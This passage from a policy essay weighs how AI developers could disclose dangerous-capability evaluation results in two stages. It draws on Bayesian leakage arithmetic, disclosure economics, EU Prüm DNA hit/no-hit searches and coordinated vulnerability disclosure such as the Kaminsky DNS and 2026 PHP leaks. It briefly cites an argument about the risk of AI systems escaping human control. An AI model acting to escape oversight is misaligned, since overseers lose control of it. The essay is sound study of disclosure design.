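Sometimes the public learns that a model is dangerous from how a company releases it. In spring 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos was too dangerous for general release and gave an early version to a small number of trusted organizations. The British AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States with access to judge the model's safety. According to CEPA, a policy institute, it published an evaluation within a week, warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. The evaluation gave the public a government laboratory's reason for thinking the company's decision was justified.

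Google gave less explanation for restricting Argon. Hürriyet Daily News, in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, quoted Kavukcuoglu as saying that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach", and reported Google's claim that Argon was a leader at finding and fixing critical software flaws. A reader could guess from this that Google was worried about hacking and that the model was good at it, but could not tell from the restricted launch whether Argon had crossed one of Google's critical levels. Companies also restrict models for commercial reasons, and two weeks of feedback from expert users is useful for any product.

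Restricting access therefore reveals roughly as much about which field the danger is in as a one-word signal would, but its meaning is less clear. If a company is going to act visibly on a dangerous evaluation result, it may as well say what the result was.

### What one hit gives away

How much an attacker learns from a signal depends on what the attacker already believed and how reliable the signal is. For example, suppose informed people think a hazardous route, meaning a way of doing harm with a model's help, is 10% likely to be feasible. Suppose also that a developer's tests produce a reported hit 90% of the time when the route is feasible and 10% of the time when it is not.

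Now imagine 1,000 routes like this one:

- 100 of them are feasible, and the tests report a hit for 90 of those.
- 900 are not feasible, and the tests report a false hit for 90 of those.

There are 180 reported hits in all, and half of them are real. One hit has raised the estimate from 10% to 50%. The same sum as a formula (Bayes' rule) is

P(feasible | hit) = (0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 0.5

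Before the signal, an attacker who could attempt only one of ten such routes would have a one-in-ten chance of choosing a feasible one. After the signal, the chance would be one in two. If a second developer then reported a hit on the same route, and its tests erred independently of the first developer's, the chance would rise to 90%. In practice, two developers often buy similar tests from the same few evaluators, so their errors would probably overlap and a second report would add less.

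The result is sensitive to the starting figures.

| Case | Estimate before | Hit reported if feasible | Hit reported if not feasible | Estimate after a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| A developer that reports whenever it cannot rule the route out | 10% | 90% | 45% | 18% |
| A route that few people had taken seriously | 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| A route that experts already expected to work | 90% | 90% | 10% | 99% |

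The percentages are invented because nobody has measured the error rates of threshold decisions, but the pattern does not depend on them. A "cannot rule out" announcement leaks much less than a demonstrated hit because many harmless models would also lead to the same announcement. Confirming something experts expected also leaks little. The third case is probably less reassuring than it looks, because the calculation assumes that the attacker already had the route on a list. For someone who had never thought of the route, most of the leak comes from hearing about it at all.

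Defenders make the same calculation. A health ministry that reads the "cannot rule out" announcement would put the chance that the hit is real at only 18%, which gives it little reason to spend money. Because the attacker reads the same public sentence, no wording can raise the ministry's estimate to 50% while leaving the attacker's at 10%. Defenders do have a head start, because the hit concerns help from Heron, which nobody outside Larkmoor can use. An attacker who believes the signal must still find a comparable model, and Larkmoor expects two rivals to have one within six months.

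### Ten answers for a thousand candidates

Larkmoor could make its signal more useful by splitting the biology threshold into several narrower ones and reporting on each. This would leak far more than one broad threshold, because each additional yes-or-no answer would help narrow down what the model can do.

Suppose a reader knows that the worrying capability is one of 1,000 equally likely candidates. A yes-or-no answer that rules out half of them leaves 500, the next leaves 250, and after ten such answers only one remains. In general, *n* well-chosen answers can distinguish 2 to the power of *n* possibilities, and 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. A "no" rules out as many candidates as a "yes", so a company that publishes a full table of results has supplied all ten answers even if most of the results are comforting.

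Real thresholds would not divide the candidates so neatly, because companies choose them to manage risk and an attacker cannot pick the questions. Test results are also sometimes wrong. If each answer is right 90% of the time, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time, so a careful reader would want extra answers to catch the errors. But an uneven threshold can reveal more in a single answer. Suppose a threshold covers only ten of the 1,000 candidates. The answer is nearly always "no", which rules out just those ten. A "yes", which is when the company issues a warning, rules out the other 990. If the threshold had covered 500 candidates, a "yes" would have left the reader with 500.

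Readers can learn more by combining announcements. A company reports on each new model, and its rivals report against thresholds that partly overlap with its own. If a company revises a threshold and reports against both versions, readers can use any difference between the results to narrow down what the model can do. A "yes" at a lower biology threshold and a "no" at a higher one on the same scale place the model between the two. Protective advice is a further clue, since people who learn which defenses to replace also learn which are weak.

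Google's framework uses fairly coarse categories. It groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, so a hit reported only by category would not identify the kind of weapon. For disclosure between developers, Shevlane and colleagues recommend that thresholds also be high, to avoid sharing "granular information". A high threshold produces fewer hits and so reveals less. It also delays the warning until the model is well past the point at which preparation could usefully have begun, a drawback they do not dwell on.

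Coarse signals are poorly suited to the people who have to act on them. The official who told Larkmoor that its sentence was no use to the ministry was, in effect, asking for a few of those ten answers. A developer can reasonably give those answers to the ministry in the second-stage disclosure and leave them out of the public signal.

### How silence becomes evidence

A developer may not avoid all this by saying nothing until it is ready, because how well silence works depends on what readers expect to hear. Two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, explain why silence can fail to hide bad news.

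Their argument concerns sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it. A seller may stay silent but cannot lie. The seller with the best goods discloses their quality, because buyers would otherwise pay only an average price. Buyers then know that the silent sellers don't have the best goods, so they lower their estimate of what those sellers have. That gives the second-best seller a reason to disclose, then the third-best, until only the seller with the worst goods is silent and buyers correctly infer their quality. Economists call this unraveling.

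Something similar could happen with dangerous capabilities. A company whose model is far below a threshold gains by saying so, because customers and regulators relax. Once most such companies do, readers start to worry about the ones that don't. In another invented example, 200 of 1,000 models have crossed a threshold. At first nobody expects reports, and developers publish a result for 30% of the models that have not crossed and 10% of those that have. Of the 740 models with no result, 180 have crossed, or 24%, which is barely above the 20% that a reader would have assumed anyway. Later, publishing becomes normal, and developers report on 95% of the models that have not crossed and 40% of those that have. Only 160 models now have no result, and 120 of them have crossed, so a model with no published result has a 75% chance of having crossed.

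In 2025 AI companies were still close to the first situation. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without its safety report, and Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported complaints that the company had broken promises to the US government and at an international summit. The critics were objecting to a missing document, not to a suspected weapons capability. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Fortune pointed out that OpenAI also advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o, which had posed some risk, though below the company's threshold. It was unknown whether GPT-4.1 exceeded that threshold, and readers could not infer much from the missing report because OpenAI had given another explanation for it.

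The economists' result also depends on conditions that AI evaluation only partly meets. Readers must know that the company has an answer, but a developer in its third week of expert testing may not have one yet. The company must be able to prove its answer, but outsiders mostly have to take its word. Everyone must also agree on which result is good news. Some investors would be impressed to hear that a model had crossed a cyber threshold, in which case the silent companies might be the ones with mediocre models.

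Legal duties to report will push readers towards the later situation, because a developer that misses a deadline has fewer innocent explanations. A developer can weaken the inference by publishing on fixed dates whether or not it has found anything, and by saying when testing is unfinished. It could instead always refuse to answer, as governments do when they "neither confirm nor deny", but then it could never give a warning.

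### Would the news make rivals race?

Attackers are only one audience for a signal. Shevlane and colleagues warned that evaluation results could prompt new spending on weapons programmes and offensive hacking. They also expected rival AI companies to rush. Rivals can learn from a report that a product is coming and that the new model is strong, since a model that is unusually good at something dangerous is usually good at most other things. Companies that learn they are behind may cut back on safety work to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues suggested limiting early reports of capabilities to high thresholds and having developers tell one another promptly about alignment problems.

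One of its co-authors, Paul Christiano, argued for more openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He favored publishing the tasks, the test methods and a good deal about how the tested systems worked, along with the results. His "wild guess" was that the benefits are five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI development.

Christiano argued that disclosing AI capabilities helps because people who underestimate a model take too few precautions. A developer that thinks its model is harmless will not pay for strong security against theft, and governments respond mainly to evidence of what AI can do. Christiano expected disclosure to speed up AI progress only modestly. It would teach outsiders the most, because the people pushing AI forward hardest already have a good sense of what models can do. Those people are short of chips and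 trained researchers, so exciting them further has a diminishing effect. Extra investment today also uses up easy improvements that someone would otherwise have made later. Christiano guessed that speeding up progress by one day now would slow it by about half a day later, and that a day when AI is very powerful is worth perhaps twice as much for safety work as a day now. On those figures, the loss and the gain are about equal.

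Much of the disagreement is about which risks to count. Christiano was writing mainly about the risk of AI systems escaping human control and did not weigh what a weapon-maker might learn, so a reader who accepts the whole argument could still oppose publishing a biology result. On racing, though, the case for openness seems stronger than the case against it when applied to a first-stage signal. If Christiano is right that publishing test methods and detailed results speeds up development only slightly, a one-sentence signal should speed it up even less. Companies also advertise the abilities of their released models at every launch, so rivals learn little more from a threshold report published the same day. The concern about racing is stronger for an unreleased model such as Heron, because competitors may not know it exists.

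Announcing a danger might even slow rivals down. Amodei presented Anthropic's delay in November 2026 as an example meant to encourage other companies to adopt similar practices, while also suggesting that Anthropic would not simply let competitors pass it. A rival could treat that announcement as a reason for caution or as a six-week chance to catch up. The racing argument and the reply to it are both informed guesses about which reaction is more common.

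### Reasons to overstate and to understate

The calculations so far assume that false hits are honest mistakes. But a company also has motives to report a hit it doubts, or to avoid reporting one it believes is real.

The main reason to overstate is publicity. A warning that a model can break into well-defended systems is also a claim that it is the best model available for cybersecurity work. When Google announced Argon, the company withheld the model for fear of hackers, promoted its skill at finding flaws, and said it had already found a critical one in software that hospitals use worldwide. All of that may be accurate, and the find was useful, but the announcement reads much like advertising. Companies can exaggerate especially easily by saying they "cannot rule out" a danger, because outsiders have almost no way to prove that they could have.

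Companies have a more direct incentive to understate results. Reaching a threshold triggers obligations under a company's own policy. Under Google's framework, for example, a model that reaches a critical level for misuse needs a further assessment of the remaining risk before outside release, supported by a written case that it is safe. Governments may also intervene. The US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to its publicly released Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, and companies that remember this may hesitate to volunteer that a model has reached a threshold. The simplest way to understate is to avoid asking whether it has. A company that classes a new model as outside the frontier, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, can market it as an improvement without publishing anything about thresholds.

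The rules also let a company use its judgement in its own favour. If a Gemini model sets off an alert but Google decides that its capabilities are still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but it means that the company a hit would hurt also decides where the threshold sits. Google may also count in a model's favour that other public models have similar abilities and few safeguards, so a rival's hit can make its own easier to justify. A commentary on the framework, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed its new lower thresholds but objected that it still relies on internal judgement "with limited external accountability".

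Readers can partly allow for these motives. A company that gives up sales after announcing that its model has reached a threshold is more believable than one that makes the announcement at a product launch, although a company that delays briefly may lose few sales and attract a great deal of attention. A test by an outside party is better evidence. The British institute's evaluation made the warning about Mythos hard to dismiss as advertising. The year before, according to CEPA, the same institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release. That gave the public some evidence about the safeguards from a source other than the company selling the model.

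## Hit/no-hit searches between police forces

Police forces in the European Union already practise two-stage disclosure. When one country searches another's DNA or fingerprint database, it first learns only whether there is a match, or "hit". If there is, it has to ask separately for the person's name. The system is called Prüm, after the German town where seven countries signed the original treaty in 2005, and it became EU law in 2008. It has produced many thousands of hits, enough to show how often a hit is wrong and how often it doesn't advance an investigation.

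### From a bloodstain to a name

Suppose Dutch police find blood on a broken window, and it matches nobody in the Dutch database. A laboratory has turned the blood into a DNA profile, a row of numbers describing standard places on a person's DNA called loci. The custodian of the Dutch database, van der Beek (2011), in *Forensic DNA Profiles Crossing Borders in Europe*, explains how a search abroad works. For a search in Germany, the steps are these:

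1. Dutch software copies the profile into a separate database for foreign searches. The Netherlands keeps some profiles out of it, including stains that have already led to a person.
2. The software encrypts the profile and sends it to Germany over a closed government network.
3. German software compares it with the profiles in the German database.
4. The Dutch receive a hit or a no-hit, with a reference number for any matching record. German officials can see the result too.
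5. If the Dutch want the name, they ask for it through the ordinary procedures for legal assistance between countries.

A hit on its own does not identify anyone. According to the UK government's *Prüm business and implementation case*, a country may ask for the person's details once scientists have verified the hit, but does not have to. In a British pilot, officials sent close to 2,500 profiles to four countries and got 118 hits.

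Under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Prüm II Regulation* (2024), the reply includes the matching DNA profile as well as a yes or no, so the requesting country can check the comparison itself. The profile carries no name, and only the country that holds the record can link it to a person. A recipient could not check Larkmoor's one-sentence signal in this way unless the company also published its harmless stand-in tasks.

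### What the 2024 regulation changes

The regulation keeps the two stages and sets stricter conditions for moving from the first to the second. Software still runs the search, but a qualified member of staff must confirm a match by hand before a country can obtain a name. The requesting country must also describe the facts of the case and the offence, so that the other country can judge whether the request is proportionate.

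Once it has done so, the country holding the record has 48 hours to return a set of "core data", unless its own law requires a judge's permission first. A person has to approve the release. Under the regulation, the set contains names and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, gender, when and where police took the sample, and the case it belongs to. If the match is with another unidentified stain, the country returns only the information about the sample and the case.

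The regulation also replaces direct links between countries with a central router. Each country previously needed at least 26 connections for each type of data, and now it will need one. Countries will be able to search facial images as well as DNA and fingerprints, and those that choose to can search one another's police records. Both new kinds of search are limited to offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least a year.

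Most of this has not started. eu-LISA, the EU agency responsible for the router, plans to switch it on in the second quarter of 2027, and the 48-hour deadline takes effect when the router starts. The European Commission's *Decisión de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1064 de la Comisión* (2026), which contains technical rules for the router, calls the search the "first phase" and the exchange of core data the "second phase". The evidence on how well hit/no-hit searching works comes from the older system.

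### Hits that happen by chance

Two people can have the same numbers at every locus that a laboratory managed to read. This is very unlikely for any one pair of people, but a search between national databases compares an enormous number of pairs. Tully and Pope (2014), in *Statistical Study*, a report on whether Britain should take part in Prüm, give the formula:

expected chance matches = profiles in one database × profiles in the other × probability that two unrelated profiles match

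Checking a database of 100,000 crime stains against a database of 1,000,000 people requires 100 billion comparisons. If the probability of a chance match is one in a billion, about 100 hits will be false. If both databases double in size, the number rises to about 400. A detective who searches for a single stain has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false hit, so the problem is hard to notice when working on one case.

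Whether 100 false hits matter depends on the number of real hits. They make up a tenth of all hits if there are 900 real ones, but four-fifths if there are only 25.

The probability of a false match also rises steeply when a profile is incomplete. Old or mixed samples often yield only some of the loci, and the EU's *Council Decision 2008/616/JHA* (2008) lets the software report a hit when six loci match. French and Dutch experience collected by Tully and Pope shows how much match quality matters.

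| Loci that match | Share of hits that were real |
|---|---|
| 6 | 26–38% |
| 7 | 82–94% |
| 8 or more | about 98% or higher |

Their formula's predictions were fairly close to the results of real searches. It predicted 259 chance matches between French stains and the German database, and analysts had found 211. For French stains and the Dutch database, it predicted 57 and they had found 51. Tully and Pope expected a first full search of British stains to produce about 14,000 real matches. Their estimates of chance matches for twelve countries add up to about 960, more than 90% of them at six loci. The overall error rate of about 6% would therefore have been a poor guide to the chance that a particular six-locus hit was false.

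Van der Beek describes one Dutch stain that matched two different people in Germany at six loci. Further DNA testing showed that the stain came from neither of them.

Searching for missed hits made the problem worse. A typing error in one profile can hide a real match, so the software also reports "near matches", which agree at six or more loci and differ at one. By July 2011 the Netherlands had 10,138 international matches, of which 3,676 were six-locus near matches. Dutch staff investigated these only when the crime was serious and the mismatch had a plausible technical cause, and they found one real match. The thousands they set aside may have included others, but van der Beek's calculations suggested that nearly all were chance matches.

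A developer that reports whenever it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability faces the same trade-off. Running more tests also produces more false alarms. A company that runs 200 tests a year, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, should expect two false alarms a year even if none of its models is dangerous.

Police can often check for a false hit by going back to the sample and reading more loci. Tully and Pope recommended doing this for every six- or seven-locus match of interest. They also advised Britain to require at least ten matching loci before giving another country a person's details, or possibly eight in very serious cases. The software could then report weak hits while officials kept a higher standard for the second stage. Similarly, an AI developer could warn a ministry early, on weak evidence, and release hazardous details only after more thorough tests.

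### Hits that lead nowhere

A correct hit has no effect until someone acts on it. The Netherlands reached its 25,000th international DNA match in February 2015, according to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *25.000ste internationale match* (2015). More than a year and a half later, the institute announced the 10,000th match reported to prosecutors in *10,000th international DNA match reported* (2016). Staff had agreed with Dutch prosecutors which matches to report, and evidently reported well under half.

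Much of that gap is harmless. A foreign stain that matches someone in a Dutch prison may interest only the foreign police, and other matches are duplicates or false. But the number of hits, which officials like to celebrate, is a poor measure of how many cases the system helped to solve. The 2024 regulation should make the gap easier to measure, because it provides for separate counts of confirmed matches that did and did not lead to an exchange of core data.

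Delay is harder to measure. The older system sent requests for names through existing police and judicial channels, so the wait depended on those channels. The 48-hour rule is meant to shorten it, but the 48 hours start only after a qualified person has confirmed the match and sent the description of the case. A police force with too few qualified staff can still leave a hit unreviewed for months without missing a deadline.

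Tully and Pope warned that if Britain received weak matches and followed up only some, it might later emerge that it had held the information needed to identify an offender and had not acted on it. A health ministry that receives a warning about an AI model and does nothing takes the same risk, which may be one reason to prefer a vague warning or none.

Countries also joined at very different speeds. All 27 EU members at the time were supposed to be exchanging data by 26 August 2011, but van der Beek counted only 11 that could exchange DNA profiles, and not all 11 had connected to one another. By February 2015 the Netherlands was exchanging profiles with 20 of the 27 other member states. Comparisons with Belgium, which had joined the previous summer, had already produced 2,064 matches. Many of the matching profiles had probably been in the two databases for years.

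A Dutch detective who got no hits in 2011 could therefore conclude little about most of Europe. A search that found no match is easy to confuse with one that was never run. The new router should help to separate the two, because it notifies the requesting country when another country's database does not respond in time. Companies' reports on AI models should likewise distinguish a test that found no threshold crossing from a test that was not run.

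### Hiding the question as well

In a Prüm search, the queried country receives the DNA profile and can see whether it matched. Financial investigators have a method that reveals less. Each EU country has a financial intelligence unit that receives reports of suspicious transactions from banks, and the units compare data through a network called FIU.net. *EU financial crime intelligence-sharing platform upgrade goes live* (Global Government Fintech, 2025) reports that a new version of the network started on 3 February 2025.

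The blog post *fintracer and friends* (2023) identifies FIU.net's matching method as ma3tch. FCInet, a related network for tax and financial-crime investigators, also uses ma3tch and describes how it works. Suppose the Dutch unit wants to know whether Spain is interested in any of the same people. Dutch software turns each name into a code, packs the codes into a filter and sends the filter to Spain. Spanish software codes its own names in the same way and checks them against the filter. Spain learns where the two lists seem to overlap, and the Dutch do not learn which names Spain checked. Each side keeps its files until it decides to send something.

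Codes of this kind usually come from a hash function, a formula that always gives the same output for the same input and is very hard to run backwards. A small difference in spelling produces a different code, so the units have to put their data into a standard form first. Someone who can guess the inputs can also get around the coding by running every likely name through the formula and checking which ones appear in the filter. Prüm II will code names in police-record searches too, and under the regulation no country should be able to undo the coding.

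Hiding the question would be valuable when asking about dangerous AI capabilities, because a question can be an attention hazard. If a defence agency asks a developer whether its model can help with a particular method, the developer learns that the method worries the agency. With hidden matching, the agency could compare its list of concerns with the developer's list of findings without revealing either list in full.

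The weaknesses would be more serious here than in finance, however. Two organizations rarely describe a capability in the same words, so they would need a shared catalogue of possible findings. If the catalogue had 500 entries, anyone who received a simple filter could encode all 500 and check which ones the other side had listed. More elaborate methods prevent this by making both sides take part in every comparison. But they still need the catalogue, and writing it would collect dangerous ideas in one place.

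### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Dutch and German DNA profiles can be compared because laboratories measure agreed loci and record the results in an agreed form. Small differences in format still caused a great deal of trouble. Van der Beek traced most of the six-locus near matches to more than 600,000 German profiles that shared only seven loci with most Dutch ones. AI developers each set their own thresholds and tests, so they are much further from a common format.

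A police hit also concerns a record that existed before the search. The stain either came from that person or did not, and more testing will usually settle it. Larkmoor's hit is the judgement of four out of five biologists about what a model could do in circumstances that nobody can safely create. More testing might persuade the fifth biologist, but there is no equivalent of testing another four DNA loci.

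Another difference is who starts the exchange. Dutch police start with a stain and a crime, so they know what to ask and what they will do with the answer, whereas Larkmoor would be sending its warning to people who have not asked for it. The health ministry official who found the draft signal useless was in the position of a police force that receives a hit but has no crime to connect it to.

The most important difference is how much harm a bare hit can do. Someone who intercepted a reply from Germany would see some numbers and a reference code, and could do little with either. News that a model can replace weapons specialists may be dangerous by itself, as the calculations about attackers showed. Prüm hits also go only to the two police forces concerned, whereas a public threshold signal reaches everyone. When the main hazard is people learning that a model has crossed the threshold, a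 confidential notice to a government would be closer to police practice than a public statement.

Public law governs the second stage. Police may use what they receive only for the purpose the other country supplied it for, and must get permission before passing it to a country outside the EU. Member states must make misuse punishable. A developer can write similar limits into a contract with a chosen recipient, but cannot make breaching them an offence.

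The countries also benefit from each other's records, because any country that wants to search police records through Prüm II must open its own to the rest. Larkmoor would get nothing comparable from a health ministry, and sharing with its competitors might help them. If only developers who reported their own hits could see the details of others' hits, companies would have a reason to take part, but also a reason to report trivial hits.

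### What a developer could borrow

Several features of Prüm would still work without a common format or a police force. Larkmoor could give its signal a reference number tied to one fixed version of the file. The ministry, a rival and an outside evaluator would then know they were discussing the same finding, but could learn nothing about it from the number. A cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital seal, could later show that nobody had altered the file.

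The separate request would also work well for AI evaluation results. An official who wanted details would quote the number, state the task that required them, and receive the information agreed in advance for that kind of recipient. A deadline like the 48-hour one would stop the company from stalling. In Prüm, the holder of the data makes the final decision, which is reasonable between governments, but an independent custodian like the one that controls Microsoft's protein data would be better for requests from outside evaluators.

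Prüm II also requires each country to record the reason for every search, and the authorities to log who asked, when, and which databases replied. They normally erase these records after three years. A developer's log should also record what the developer told each recipient, so that someone can work out how much it has disclosed in total. Bernasco, Lammers and van der Beek, in *Cross-Border Crime Patterns Unveiled by Exchange of DNA Profiles*, used Prüm matches to study how crime crosses borders. A spy could similarly look for patterns in a log of enquiries about dangerous capabilities, so the log would need careful protection.

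Limits on queries need more adaptation. Prüm II lets countries cap the number of fingerprint and facial-image searches they will accept in a day, to keep computers from being overloaded. For DNA, the Commission's technical rules allow up to 500 profiles in a single query. A developer would need a far lower limit because ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility in a thousand. The limit should cover all recipients together, because they may share answers.

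A developer should also decide in advance when it would stop sharing. In June 2026 the European Commission opened a consultation on extending Prüm to trusted countries outside the EU, with a power to suspend or revoke their access, according to Biometric Update's *Europe seeks feedback on plan for sharing biometric data* (2026). In October the Dutch government went further and called for police data deals to end after a "regime change", according to Euronews' *The Hague wants EU police data deals to end after ‘regime change’* (2026). Cutting off a partner works reasonably well in a search system, because each new search needs a new answer. It would achieve little if Larkmoor had already handed over the whole file. This is a good reason for the company to answer specific requests instead.

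## Coordinated disclosure of software vulnerabilities

Prüm depends on governments having agreed in advance to answer one another, but someone who finds a dangerous flaw in another company's software usually has no such agreement. The finder wants the company to repair the flaw and users to install the repair, but anything published before then also helps attackers. Over about three decades, security researchers and software companies have worked out a routine for this, known as coordinated disclosure.

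### From a report to a patch

The finder first reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company or volunteer project that maintains the software. The vendor checks the report and writes a patch, an update that repairs the flaw. Both sides keep to an embargo until the patch is out. They then publish an advisory that lists the vulnerable versions and tells users what to install. The advisory identifies the flaw by a reference number called a CVE identifier. The finder often publishes the technical details too, so that other researchers can learn from them and check that the patch works.

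Coordinated disclosure takes time that the people involved may not have. Around 70% of websites use the programming language PHP, and a small group of volunteers and contractors looks after its security. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises maintainers to acknowledge a report quickly, even if they have nothing substantial to say, and to promise only dates they can meet. PHP's own security team doesn't give a verdict on a report until a member has read it and tried to reproduce it (Daubois, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, 2026). AI tools have made this harder by increasing the number of reports. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce (PHP Foundation, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening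 PHP Security*, 2026).

Many flaws affect several vendors, and a finder may not know every affected vendor or may get no reply. A coordinator can then take over. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has accepted reports since 1988. It contacts the affected vendors, arranges an embargo and publishes an advisory once fixes are available. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) value this arrangement because no single vendor can suppress the finding indefinitely.

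Deadlines exist because a vendor has little reason to hurry while a flaw is secret. Repairs cost the vendor money, and its customers bear most of the risk of waiting. CERT/CC therefore normally publishes the flaw 45 days after its first attempt to contact the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that public disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. That is the effect of publication itself, but a credible threat of publication probably also speeds up patching.

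### Project Zero's early announcement

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. Since 2021, when a vendor meets that deadline, Project Zero has waited 30 days after the patch before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. For example, if a vendor releases a patch on day 85, Project Zero publishes the details on day 115. If there is no patch by day 90, it publishes the details that day, unless the vendor is close enough to finishing to get a 14-day extension. When attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor has only seven days to patch it.

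Project Zero's own figures suggest that vendors have adapted to its deadline. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) reports that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Vendors fixed 351 of the 376 flaws that the team reported under its standard deadline from 2019 to 2021. Other things also changed over those years, including how vendors deliver updates, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the deadline.

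In July 2025, Project Zero said in *Policy and Disclosure: 2025 Edition* that it would add a first stage to its disclosures by announcing each report within about a week of making it. The announcement gives the vendor, the product, the report date and the date the 90-day deadline expires, but no technical details. It is mainly for companies that build on other companies' software. A phone maker, for example, may need to integrate a chip supplier's fix into its own system, and can learn from the announcement that a fix should be coming. Google presented the policy as a trial and conceded that it would bring unwelcome attention to vendors with no downstream companies to warn.

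Some of that attention has fallen on volunteers. In late 2025, the maintainers of FFmpeg, a free video tool that many large companies rely on, complained that Google was sending them flaws found by AI and starting a public countdown to disclosure without sending patches or money. *FFmpeg to Google: Fund Us or Stop Sending Bugs*, published in The New Stack, describes the dispute. There is much less evidence on whether downstream companies patch sooner and whether attackers use the announcements to choose targets, which are the effects that matter most for two-stage disclosure.

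The calculations about bare threshold signals suggest that the leak is usually small. Attackers already assume that a large operating system contains undiscovered flaws, so they learn little from an announcement that Project Zero has found one. The same announcement about a small program that few people have examined would reveal more, particularly now that attackers can use an AI model to search the whole program with little effort. The announcements also omit the flaw's severity. If they included it, attackers could ignore minor flaws and search only for serious ones.

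### Thirteen days in 2008

The best-known attempt to announce a flaw while withholding its details involved the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. In early 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found that attackers could trick many DNS servers into storing false addresses. Someone typing their bank's name could then reach a criminal's copy of its website. The flaw was in the design of DNS, so it affected many vendors' products.

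Kaminsky told the people who could fix the DNS flaw. Sixteen of them met at Microsoft's headquarters in March, and the vendors worked on patches in secret for more than three months before releasing them together on 8 July. Kaminsky announced that the flaw was serious, urged everyone to install the patches and asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he explained it at a conference on 6 August. This schedule would have given DNS operators about 30 days to install the patches before the details were public.

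Some experts doubted that Kaminsky had found anything new, and they could not check because he had withheld the details. He explained the flaw by telephone to two of the doubters, including Thomas Ptacek of the security company Matasano. Both then vouched for him in public. This was a sensible way to make a withheld finding believable, but it also gave more people the details.

On 21 July the researcher Thomas Dullien, better known as Halvar Flake, published a guess at the flaw. Dullien was not a DNS specialist, but the guess was close. Matasano had prepared an explanation to publish once the details became public, and posted it by mistake that day. The company removed it and apologized, but copies were already circulating. Two days later, attack code was available in Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing security. Before the end of the month, attackers had used the flaw against a DNS server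 run by the telephone company AT&T and sent some of its users to a fake copy of Google's home page.

The secret had lasted 13 of the intended 30 days. In that time, the share of people with a vulnerable DNS server among those using Kaminsky's online test fell from 86% to 52%. Visitors to a security researcher's website are not a random sample, but the announcement evidently got many servers repaired before attack code was public. It would have achieved much less without the patches. But the patches also helped Dullien, because anyone could examine them to see which part of DNS the vendors had strengthened.

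When a first-stage signal reveals where a serious flaw is and roughly how bad it is, every capable researcher who reads it can try to work out the rest. Larkmoor should assume the same of its own signal. If Kaminsky's case is any guide, the details would stay secret for a couple of weeks after the company disclosed that it had a finding, so it would need to have its protective advice ready on the day of the signal.

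### The PHP leak of October 2026

Kaminsky's secret lasted until users had patches to install, but in October 2026, news of two critical PHP flaws got out before patches were available. The flaws, which the press called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without a password under some conditions.

PHP's developers first saw signs of one flaw in 2024. At the time, nobody could show how to attack it, and the security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on a repair. Every option risked breaking something else. The PHP Foundation later called the delay "a structural failure". On 30 July 2026, the security company Calif began to audit PHP under an OpenAI programme that gives free software projects access to its restricted cybersecurity models. On 11 August, Calif and OpenAI separately reported the same underlying fault, and Calif had shown that attackers could use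 it to take over a server. Another company, Wiz, reported an attack on 24 August.

Everyone involved agreed not to disclose the PHP flaws until the patches were ready. They did so because current AI models can quickly produce an attack once a flaw is known, according to Krazit (2026) in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*. The developers planned to release the patches on 22 October, 72 days after the first reports.

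The embargo held until two days before that date. This account of how it broke down comes from Constantin (2026), *A structural failure*, and Greig (2026), *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE identifiers begin to circulate online, with a severity score of 10.0 instead of the correct 9.2 and no technical details |
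| Later that day | The PHP team confirms that patches are coming and moves the release forward to 21 October |
| About 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working; it deletes the video, but copies spread |
| Early on 21 October | Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the patches in confidence, publishes versions of PHP that contain them |
| 21 October, scheduled for 14:00 | The PHP team releases the patches to everyone |

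*Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the first leak came from a post on the forum Hacker News. The PHP team could not simply release the patches that afternoon, because distributors were still packaging them and many users would have had no easy way to install them. Instead, it issued a first-stage notice that gave the number of flaws, their severity and the release time, but not what the flaws were or which versions had them, according to *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026). The team also warned in the notice that the patches might come sooner if details became public or attacks began.

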